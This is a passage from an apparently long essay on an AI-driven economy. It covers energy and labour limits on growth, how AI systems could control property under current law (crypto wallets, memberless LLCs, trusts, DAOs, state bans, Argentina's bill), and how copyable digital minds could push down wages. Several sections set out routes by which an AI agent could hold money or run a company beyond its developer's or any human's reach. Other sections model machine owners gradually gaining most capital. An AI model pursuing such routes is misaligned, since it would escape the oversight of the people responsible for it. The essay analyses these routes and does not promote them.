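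Energy sets a more definite limit. Suppose a solar panel takes p years to generate as much energy as it took to make, and the economy spends a share f of its electricity on making panels. Then the number of panels can't grow faster than f/p per year. Estimates of p for modern panels are typically around one year, so if half of all electricity went into making panels, their number could double no faster than every 1.4 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* applies the same principle to every industry, because the time an industry takes to pay for its own capital limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

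Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, but oil would run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels of oil, while only about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. There is much more coal, though burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

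Ore is a weaker constraint. Iron and aluminium are abundant, but copper is harder to obtain. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore of about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is such a small part of the economy that doubling or tripling the equipment needed to mine several metals would barely change the overall growth rate.

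### Jobs robots can't do, and laws against them

Economists disagree about how much a few unautomated jobs would hold back growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft they call very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that essential tasks that improve slowly would restrain explosive growth, because these "weak links" limit everything that depends on them.

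Binder replies that if people still had to do, for example, one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last task by then. The argument weakens quickly if robots can do less. If people had to do one task in four, production could only quadruple before labour ran short, which would take two years at the same rate. The argument also assumes that an accountant who loses her job can and will become, say, a maintenance technician.

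Governments could also choose to prevent such growth. Binder thinks regulation would delay it but probably not stop it, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere and would make its host country rich and militarily powerful. A country that refused would fall behind one that didn't. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much.

This argument assumes that any willing country could get the equipment. Only a few companies make chip-making machines, and the governments of the countries where they are based could slow an automated economy elsewhere by restricting exports. Those governments would lose much of that power once such an economy could make its own chips.

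## Can an AI own property under present law?

An automated economy would need land, mines and factories, all of which now belong to people, organisations or states. AI systems cannot own anything in their own names. But they can already control some assets they don't own, and some legal scholars argue that a program could direct a company that owns property of every kind. The security of either arrangement depends largely on how courts respond to challenges.

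### What a legal person is

A legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name. Ownership is a set of such rights. The owner of a house may live in it, sell it and keep other people out, and can ask a court to enforce these rights. Something that isn't a legal person has no rights for a court to enforce, so it can't own the house.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so lawmakers could make almost anything a person. The bundle theory, which Liebman associates with the legal scholar Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a cluster of separate features, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. On that view, a legislature could let an AI system hold a bank account without letting it vote.

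Neither theory requires a person to be human, or even alive. Liebman notes that corporations, ships and municipalities already count as legal persons. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person too, with two human guardians to act for it.

Corporations are legal persons for practical reasons. When a company owns its own assets, thousands of investors can pool their money, the business can outlive them, and lenders know which assets they can claim if it fails. The separation holds even when a company has only one owner. A landowner named Macaura sold the timber on his estate to a company he owned, but kept insuring the timber in his own name. After a fire destroyed it, the insurers refused to pay. In 1925 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with them because the timber belonged to the company and Macaura had no legal interest in it to insure.

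An AI system can make decisions but lacks the legal standing of a company, which has no mind and acts only through the people who run it. The chips an AI runs on are ordinary goods, and its developer usually protects the weights through secrecy and contracts. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), it is unsettled whether the law should treat AI as a product, a service or something else, but in each of these categories it is something that people own or supply. Its earnings go to whoever operates it.

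### Title and control

Something the law treats as property can still manage property. Roman law treated slaves as things their masters owned, yet many slaves ran businesses with a fund called the *peculium*. The slave controlled the fund, meaning he had the practical ability to use or move it. The master held title, which is ownership that courts will enforce, and could take the fund back.

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet is in a similar position, except that its master may be unable to take anything back. The wallet holds a private key, a long secret number that the agent uses to sign payments digitally. The computers that run the network check the signature before they record a payment, but they don't check who or what produced it. If the agent created the key and keeps it where the developer can't read it, only the agent can spend the coins.

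Cryptocurrency held by an AI agent still belongs to someone else. Courts in several countries treat cryptocurrency as property, and if the developer supplied the coins, or the agent earned them while working for the developer, the developer almost certainly owns them.

| Event | What the agent can do with control alone | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | Move the coins first, if it notices in time | The developer can sue the thief, but the agent can't |
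| A customer refuses to pay | Stop working for the customer | The developer can sue for the money |
| The developer goes bankrupt | Refuse to sign any payment | Creditors can claim the coins |
| The developer dies | Go on spending | The coins pass to the developer's heirs |

A court can't make a cryptocurrency network reverse a payment, but it can give orders to exchanges and token issuers. An exchange can refuse to turn an AI agent's coins into ordinary money, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze those held at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, so an agent's control over it is harder to take away.

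Control matters much less for other kinds of property. A land registry records a named owner, and a court can send officers to remove anyone who occupies the land without permission. Bank accounts, company shares and mining licences must also be in a legal person's name. An agent with a wallet could rent computers and pay people to work for it, but it couldn't own the mines and chip factories that machine life would need to grow. It could pay someone to hold these assets for it, but it would have no right to sue if that person kept them.

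An agent with no operator is a harder case. Suppose a developer releases an agent, keeps no copy of the key to its cryptocurrency wallet and gives up any claim to the money. In many legal systems, a person who takes possession of abandoned goods and means to keep them becomes their owner, and the state can claim some kinds of ownerless property. Neither rule would make the agent the owner, because it isn't a legal person. But nobody else could spend the money without the key, so the agent would still control it without any legal right to it.

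### The Thaler cases

The best-known lawsuits about the legal status of AI concern inventions and pictures. In 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, began applying for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. He sought the patents for himself, as the machine's owner, rather than for DABUS. The cases therefore raised the questions of whether a machine can be an inventor and whether owning a machine gives a person title to whatever it invents.

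Thaler lost on the first issue in most of the countries where he applied. In 2022 the American appeals court for patent cases ruled that an inventor must be a human being, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023 and also rejected his claim to own what DABUS had invented. Thaler had relied on an old rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. The judges held that the rule applies to physical things but not to inventions.

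South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine applications the way larger offices do. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a compromise by allowing an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

His copyright case concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that he said another of his systems had made without human help. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, partly because American law gives the copyright in a work first to its author. The judges assumed that a machine cannot own property, and concluded that it therefore could not be an author under the statute. They also noted that copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and that the statute provides for the author's heirs. The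 US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Because Thaler wanted the rights for himself, no court had to decide whether an AI system could own something, though the judges in Washington assumed it could not. The rulings would still matter to a business with no people in it. A company can own a patent, but its title to the patent has to come from a human inventor. If software did all the inventing, the company probably could not patent the results in the United States or Britain, and would have to rely on keeping them secret.

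### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way for software to use the legal personhood of a company. It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners are called "members". Most of an LLC's internal rules come from a private contract, the operating agreement, and the law gives founders great freedom in writing it. The method has four steps, counting the transfer of assets as one.

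1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to act as a particular program decides, within the law.
3. She transfers money to the company, along with the program and perhaps the computers it runs on.
4. She withdraws from the company, which now has no members, while the operating agreement remains in force.

At the end, the company has title to the assets, and the program determines what the company does with them. The company also owns the program, which is never a legal person itself. No human has a right to the profits or the power to change the agreement.

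The last step is doubtful. Under a uniform act that many American states have copied, an LLC dissolves once it has gone 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern concludes that the founder can replace this rule with a clause that keeps the company going, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone arranges for a new member to join.

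A founder who didn't trust this reading could try setting up two LLCs, each the only member of the other. Both would then have a member, but no human would own either.

Legal persons without owners already exist. Charitable foundations in many countries have no owners, and since 2017 the Cayman Islands has had a form of company that can operate without members. These organisations still have directors who answer for what they do. Bayern's proposal is new in that software would replace the directors.

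### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, he used the title phrase for legal entities with no human controllers. He argued that algorithms could lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries, so closing one gap in American LLC law would achieve little.

He also thought governments would struggle to stop it. A company can quickly move its legal home from one state or country to another. States compete for the fees companies pay, which discourages strict rules. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. Congress tried to address this last problem in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all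 companies formed in the United States.

LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, since the threat of prison doesn't deter a program. A company would give the program a name to trade under, and the people who dealt with it might never learn that no human was involved. He was speculating at the time, and the agents that have since tried to run businesses have mostly needed a human sponsor. But concealment gets easier as more ordinary companies let software answer their emails and pay their bills, because customers then have less reason to suspect that a company has no people running it.

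### Trusts and DAOs

An AI could benefit from property without owning it if the property were held in a trust. A trustee holds title to assets and must use them for somebody else or for a stated purpose. For example, a donor could give $10 million to a trust company and instruct it to spend the money on electricity and hardware for an AI system.

Courts enforce trusts mainly at the request of the people who benefit, and an AI system can't bring a case. Pets pose the same problem, and many American states let an owner set up a trust for a dog, with a human appointed to enforce it. These states also allow trusts for other non-charitable purposes, often with a limit of 21 years. Some offshore jurisdictions have no such limit. The AI couldn't act as trustee, because a trustee has to be able to hold title. A human or a company would always have to hold the money for it, and a court could replace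 a trustee who followed the AI's instructions too obediently.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, come closer to management by software. A DAO keeps its money on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and follows rules in "smart contracts", programs that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. People who own the DAO's tokens usually vote on proposals. Since 2021 Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs and let smart contracts help manage them. A registered DAO is a legal person, so it can sign a lease or own a building.

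Most DAOs depend on human voters, so AI doesn't run them in any strong sense. But the technology doesn't require token holders to be human, and an AI agent that bought enough tokens could win every vote. It would then control a registered company through a wallet, without legally owning the tokens or the company's assets.

### Would courts accept such companies?

No court appears to have ruled on a company that has no members and follows a program. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about autonomous systems, argued in 2019 that Bayern's reading goes against both the wording and the evident purpose of LLC statutes. For example, an operating agreement is an agreement among members, so a judge could decide that it has no force once the last member leaves.

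A state also has simpler ways to close such a company. Every LLC must keep a registered agent, someone with an address in the state who accepts legal papers, and most must file regular reports and pay fees. The state can dissolve an LLC that doesn't meet these requirements. A competent program could meet them by hiring a firm. But the state could ask a court to dissolve the company if it broke the law, and the legislature could amend the statute at any time to require a human member.

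Courts can also disregard a company and pursue the people behind it, and they sometimes do so when an owner has used it as an empty shell to escape debts. This is harder when a company has no owners, but courts have dealt with organisations that claimed to have nobody in charge. In 2021 the founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading business, handed it over to a DAO. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one founder had told users that this would put the business beyond the reach of regulators. The commission sued the DAO itself and won by default in 2023, when a federal court in California ruled that the DAO counted as a "person" under the relevant statute, fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website. In a separate lawsuit over a theft from the platform, another judge allowed customers to argue that the token holders were business partners, which would make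 the holders personally liable.

Neither DAO case involved a registered company, so they don't settle what would happen to Bayern's memberless company. They suggest that courts will adapt old legal categories to reach the money or the people involved. But courts can do this only after somebody sues, so a memberless company that paid its suppliers and taxes might operate for years before any judge had a reason to look at it.

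Keeping one human member would remove most of the legal doubt, but that member could dismiss the program, dissolve the company and keep the money. A company with no members avoids that risk, but a court may close it. For machine life trying to keep its gains, the most stable arrangement is probably a member who never interferes, and it lasts only until that member dies, sells or changes their mind.

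### Exclusion laws in the United States

Some American states have passed exclusion laws, which forbid treating an AI system as a legal person. Idaho passed the first in 2022. According to Liebman, the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law covers animals, the environment and inanimate objects as well as AI. Utah's 2024 law bars public bodies from granting legal personhood to such things or recognising it in them.

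North Dakota's 2023 law is weaker. The original bill would have prohibited AI personhood, but Liebman explains that legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. AI Frontiers nevertheless counts the law among four state bans on AI personhood. The fourth is Tennessee's, which had become law by September 2026.

These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, which they might otherwise do case by case. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the powers of the courts. The article described the case as pending in 2026.

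Newer bills deal with property directly. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would, according to its official summary, bar any AI system from being an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. All assets associated with an AI would have to be attributed to a human or organisation responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company would be void. A court could hold a parent company liable if its AI subsidiary caused significant harm and was deliberately given too little money to pay for the damage it might do.

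The rule about control would have a limited effect on an agent with a wallet, since the network would still accept the agent's signatures. But it would settle who has title, so creditors and victims would know whom to sue. It could also produce odd results. If one company developed a model, a second adapted it and a third person ran it, the summary doesn't make clear which of them would own coins a stranger sent to the agent.

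| State | Status by December 2026 | What it does about AI and property |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies AI personhood, and so title |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for state statutes, without an outright ban |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stops public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law by September 2026 | Denies AI personhood |
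| Missouri (HB 1746) | Not enacted before the session ended in May 2026 | Would bar AI from owning or controlling property |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Not law by September 2026, and lapses if not passed by the end of December | Would bar AI from owning property |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but not enacted before the session ended in May | Would deny AI personhood, and so title |

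Wisconsin's legislature considered a similar ban on AIs owning property in 2026 but did not pass it. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, by AI Frontiers' count.

None of the four laws clearly blocks the indirect routes. AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation, so software might still direct a company that is itself a legal person. Utah and Tennessee also have separate statutes that let DAOs register as legal entities. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI.

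Missouri's ban on AI managers would come much closer to blocking Bayern's method, if courts treated a program named in an operating agreement as a manager. But American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to disputes about how it is run. A founder could therefore avoid the ban by forming the company in a more permissive state and then doing business in Missouri, the kind of escape LoPucki predicted.

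### Europe's "electronic persons"

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament considered the opposite policy. It asked the European Commission to explore creating, in the long run, a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The proposal was meant to compensate victims, but a robot would need money or insurance to pay damages, so even this narrow status would have raised the question of what a robot can own.

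In 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against giving AI systems legal personality, partly because it might let manufacturers escape responsibility. The European Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that it was unnecessary, since the harm AI systems cause can nearly always be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 accordingly places its duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI.

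### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has gone furthest towards recognising companies run by AI. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to reform the country's company law. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes a business that could operate through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. Its name would have to include "Automated".

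President Javier Milei presented this in the Financial Times as a new kind of "non-human" corporation, in which AI agents or robots would exercise independent judgement. Corporate lawyers told the news outlet CNA that the bill was less radical. An automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results, and the company would be liable for any damage its systems caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped to write the bill, compared automated companies to supermarkets that already operate without cashiers.

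Much of the confusion comes from treating employees, administrators and shareholders as one human role. A company without employees can still have administrators who run it and shareholders who own it. Milei's description and Marval's summary both mention the lack of employees, but accounts of the other two roles conflict. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing AI agents to replace people on the board. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional. If both readings were right, the bill would come close to authorising Bayern's memberless company by statute. That would be a large change, because Argentine law currently has no concept of a company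 without persons behind it, as El Cronista explains.

The bill would also create a form of company for DAOs, with clearer human roles. Stanciuc describes a human representative for acts that need a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. Token holders would have to identify themselves. A former president of the association Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that this would put off people who value anonymity.

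On any of these readings, the AI would still be an object. iProfesional notes that the company would have the rights, duties and assets, and that a program such as ChatGPT would not become a legal person. The bill would make it easier for software to direct property, but the company would hold title.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the plan before a Senate committee in June, saying there was no reason to expect non-human companies to be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The debate then stalled until the government's allies revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, after weeks of criticism, the government agreed to amend the bill, chiefly the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators,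 said the new version would require identifiable humans to be responsible for such companies. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

The government's bill was still in committee in late September. Congress's ordinary session closed on 30 November, and a presidential decree limits its extra session in December to 11 matters, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026). The full list in El Día Online's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* includes the 2027 budget, biofuels and illegal gambling, but not company law. Unless Milei adds the bill to the agenda, Congress can't pass it before 2027.

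## What happens to wages and wealth when minds can be copied?

If companies can copy digital minds cheaply, wages for any job those minds can do will tend to fall towards the cost of running one more copy. That cost could be far less than a person needs to live on. People who own shares, land or machines could still become much richer, because cheap labour would raise the income from what they own. Nobody has observed an economy like this, so these conclusions rest on models whose assumptions economists disagree about.

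### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson set out the wage argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumed that programming human-level intelligence would prove very hard, and that people would first learn to scan a brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer. He called such a model an upload. It would act like the original person and want to be paid.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to make a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which means its wages must cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The next copy could do the same. Each new lawyer pushes pay down a little, and copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest wage she would accept.

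Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones could supply the whole market, as long as there were enough of them that they couldn't agree to keep wages up. Many lawyers would then lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those still working could be copies of one person.

Selection would then push wages lower. The uploads most willing to live on little would multiply, and lenders would look for them because they were the most likely to repay. Wages could end up near subsistence, the least income that keeps a worker going, which for an upload means enough to cover hardware and electricity. Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though. If a day off makes a copy productive enough to make up for the lost work, copies that rest will outcompete those that don't, so that much leisure would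 survive.

Hanson developed the idea in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in which an "em" is a mind emulated from a brain scan. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of three things: the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two ems to compete for the work. Leaving out the last item, the hourly wage is

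w = h + T / (n · H)

Here h is the hourly cost of hardware, T is the cost of training one worker, n is the number of copies and H is the number of hours each copy works. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour, training an AI lawyer costs $1 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. A single copy would have to charge $101 an hour to break even. With 100 copies, each could charge $2 an hour, and with 10,000 copies, $1.01. Human lawyers can't spread the cost of training this way, because each of them has to go to law school.

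The argument is simpler for an AI that isn't modelled on a person, because its owner decides whether to copy it. The owner will make a copy whenever the work earns more than the copy costs, so the AI's own idea of a decent life doesn't stop wages from falling. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher. But a digital worker can do many jobs from any country, so employers could rent copies wherever no such law applied.

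Human wages might rise for years before they fall. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, which makes people more productive in the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs and wages can fall. Good pay in the early years would therefore be weak evidence against his argument. Wages would also fall in some jobs before others, since he expected uploads without good bodies to threaten programmers before janitors.

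### Comparative advantage

A standard argument in economics is that a better worker need not leave a worse one with nothing to do, because both gain if the better one specialises in the work where its advantage is greatest and the worse one in the work where its disadvantage is smallest. Suppose a digital mind and a human can each check contracts or clean rooms, with the digital mind using a robot to clean.

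| Worker | Contracts checked per hour | Rooms cleaned per hour | Contracts given up to clean one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The digital mind is better at both cleaning rooms and checking contracts, but it gives up checking 20 contracts for each room it cleans, while the human gives up only one. Both gain if the human cleans a room in return for ten checked contracts. The human gets ten contracts checked for an hour's work instead of one, and the digital mind gets a clean room by checking ten contracts instead of giving up 20.

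Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that a human's wage will cover food. Suppose the digital mind and its robot in this example cost $1 an hour, so that checking a contract costs 1 cent and cleaning a room costs 20 cents. No employer would then pay a human more than 20 cents an hour to clean rooms. That is 20 times what the human could earn by checking contracts, so the human is still better off specialising in cleaning. But a ten-hour day would bring in only $2, less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

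More generally, the most an employer would pay a human per hour is

w = c / k − s

where c is the hourly cost of a digital mind, k is the number of human hours of work it does in that time, and s is the extra cost of employing a person, such as supervision. In the example, a supervision cost of 25 cents an hour would mean that no employer hired people even if they worked for nothing.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects this extra cost to grow. In a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, he suggested that companies would design whole production processes around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. One slow or unreliable human step could then delay or spoil the rest of the process.

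Falling wages would matter less if the cost of living fell as fast. Machines could make clothes and medicines very cheaply. Food is harder to make cheaply because it needs land and sunlight that machines can also use. The sunlight that feeds one resting person could run about three digital minds, based on the earlier estimates for sunlight and the brain's computation. This competition would be weak while deserts and rooftops remained empty. If machines ever filled them, each person would have to outbid about three digital minds for the land that grew their food.

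### If computing stays scarce

A digital mind's hourly cost, c in the formula, depends on what else the computers could be doing. If every available chip can earn $50 an hour in research, using one to clean rooms for an hour means giving up $50. A person who cleans a fifth as fast could then earn up to $10 an hour. People could therefore keep decent jobs even if machines were far more capable, because the machines would earn more doing other work.

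Recent prices partly support this reply. Patel points out that NVIDIA's H100 processor cost more to rent in mid-2026 than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. He attributes this to better AI models making an hour of computing more valuable.

This kind of scarcity tends to be temporary, however, because when chips earn far more than they cost to make, manufacturers have a strong reason to make more, and rents fall back towards the cost of production. If an automated economy could double every year or two, as Binder's estimates suggest, high rents might not last long. Rents would stay high if an energy shortage or a legal limit on chips kept supply down, so a government that restricted computing might also protect wages.

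*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a 2025 model in which the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. In the model, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, and workers' share of national income approaches zero as computing expands.

That cost is very uncertain. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 processor has enough computing power to match a brain. If renting one costs $2 an hour, Restrepo's logic implies a cap on the human wage of about $2 an hour. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same work would need 100 processors, which would raise the cap to $200. Cheaper computing would lower either cap, so wages would still fall if the high estimate is right, but later.

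*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption by supposing that physical tasks, such as handling objects, need much more computing than mental ones, even though people find them easy. People could then keep physical jobs for a long time, and workers would keep a positive share of income. That share would last indefinitely only if total computing power stopped growing or no amount of it could automate those tasks.

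*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides jobs by how easily someone can measure the result. It predicts that the price of highly measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, however much skill the work takes. Work in unpredictable settings would still earn a premium, but the paper calls it precarious because a new way of measuring the result could suddenly make the job automatable. Training for a more difficult profession may therefore give little protection if its results are easy to check.

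### Work that people want a person to do

Customers value some products more because a human took part. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls these products the relational sector, and he thinks it could be much larger than live performance. Software might do a doctor's paperwork and even make the diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra to hear the result from a person.

Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When they believed only one print existed, they offered much more if a human had made it than if an AI had. When they believed there were 500, their offers for the human's print fell a lot, while offers for the AI's stayed the same. This shows that some buyers will pay for a human connection. It also suggests that the premium depends on exclusivity, so it might not support hundreds of millions of jobs. Imas says economists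 lack the data to tell how many services would keep such a premium.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the outcome could go either way but expects human services to remain a small sector. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting how people would spend money in a rich, automated future. The Mongolian might reason that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest on singers. In fact, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. For human services to dominate, people would have to tire of automated goods faster than machines could invent new ones.

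Even strong demand for human services has to be paid for out of some other income. Suppose only people buy such services, people spend a share q of their income on them, and their only other income is K, the return on capital they own. Wages W must then satisfy

W = q · (K + W), so W = K · q / (1 − q)

If people receive $100 from capital and spend a fifth of their income on one another's services, wages come to $25 and total income to $125. If they spend half, wages come to $100. But if their income from capital falls to zero, they can no longer earn wages that buy anything from machines. They could still work for each other, but they would need land to grow their own food. The future of human services therefore depends partly on whether people keep their capital.

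### How saving selects owners

People as a group could live well without wages. An Econlib post about a conversation with Hanson concludes that human and robot wages could both fall to subsistence level, while humans kept consuming far more than that because they owned capital. Hanson's 1994 essay makes the same point. Someone with shares in the companies that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer every year.

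Imas thinks such an economy is very unlikely to collapse because nobody has wages to spend, though this is a common objection. By Imas's account, a collapse would require the owners of capital to want to buy nothing more and also to stop investing. Owners who build more data centres and factories keep demand up even if they buy nothing for themselves.

This investment raises a different problem for people. Suppose humans start with 90% of all capital and machine owners with 10%. A machine owner here could be a company that software runs for its own growth, or an AI system that the law allows to own property. Everyone earns 20% a year, but humans consume a quarter of their returns and machine owners consume nothing. Human wealth then grows at 15% a year and machine wealth at 20%. By the formula for parity in the first section, the two are equal after

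t = ln(90 / 10) / (0.20 − 0.15) = 2.197 / 0.05 ≈ 44 years

By then human wealth has multiplied about 730 times, but humans own only half of the capital and their share keeps falling.

| Share of returns that humans consume | Years until machine owners hold half | Growth in human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44 | about 730 times |
| 50% | 22 | 9 times |
| 75% | 15 | 2 times |
| 100% | 11 | none |

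Like the example in the first section, the calculation assumes constant rates and unlimited resources, even though total wealth grows about 1,300-fold in the first case. It also assumes that everyone earns the same return, that people have no wages to save, and that there are no taxes, thefts or wars. At a lower return of 5% a year, with humans still consuming a quarter of their returns, parity would take longer, about 176 years.

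Lending to machine owners can make humans richer in absolute terms while making their share of wealth fall much faster. Suppose humans own $90 of every $100 of capital and machine owners own the other $10. Humans can earn 20% on investments, machine owners can earn 30%, and humans lend them all their capital at 25%. Humans then receive $22.50 a year instead of $18. Machine owners earn $30 on the full $100, pay $22.50 in interest, and keep $7.50, a 75% return on their own capital instead of 30%.

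A few owners of this kind would be enough. Imas doubts that many people want unlimited wealth, since most eventually spend it on comfort, status or gifts. Trammell replies that some do seem to want it, but they have always died, and their heirs or foundations then spent the money. An owner that didn't die, or a trust that nobody could break into, would remove this check. Machine owners also wouldn't need to value wealth for its own sake, because money is useful for almost any goal.

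### Capital in the 22nd century

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply this reasoning to inequality among people. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. But they think his argument will hold once machines can operate without workers.

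Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. In the standard model, with K as capital and L as labour,

capital income / labour income = A · (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where A is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, the top of its usual historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries. If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker cuts capital's share to 25%. If σ is 2, doubling it raises the share to 49%, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 95%.

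In that last case, wages are still about 13 times higher than at the start, although workers get a much smaller share of a far larger economy. Hanson's result differs because in his model capital can buy copied workers who compete directly with people. A falling labour share therefore doesn't imply falling wages, which would require machines that can fully replace a person.

If almost all income came from capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for American wealth, and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and much of what poorer households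 own is housing, which contributes little to producing chips or robots.

They expect the gap to keep widening, because some people save more than others and rich investors can buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary investors. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported equipment.

The eventual owners would also need to take the right amount of risk. Under the Kelly rule, an investor chooses the stakes that maximise the average logarithm of wealth. Maximising average wealth instead can lead to ruin, just as the scandal-prone AI model in the earlier example grew fastest on average but died out. In a repeated bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, an investor who stakes everything each time almost always ends up with nothing. If they stake a fifth of their wealth each time, it grows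 by about 2% a round in the long run, the highest rate any fixed fraction can achieve. Trammell and Patel argue that, over a long enough period, nearly everything would belong to patient investors who started rich and followed a rule close to this one.

### The critics

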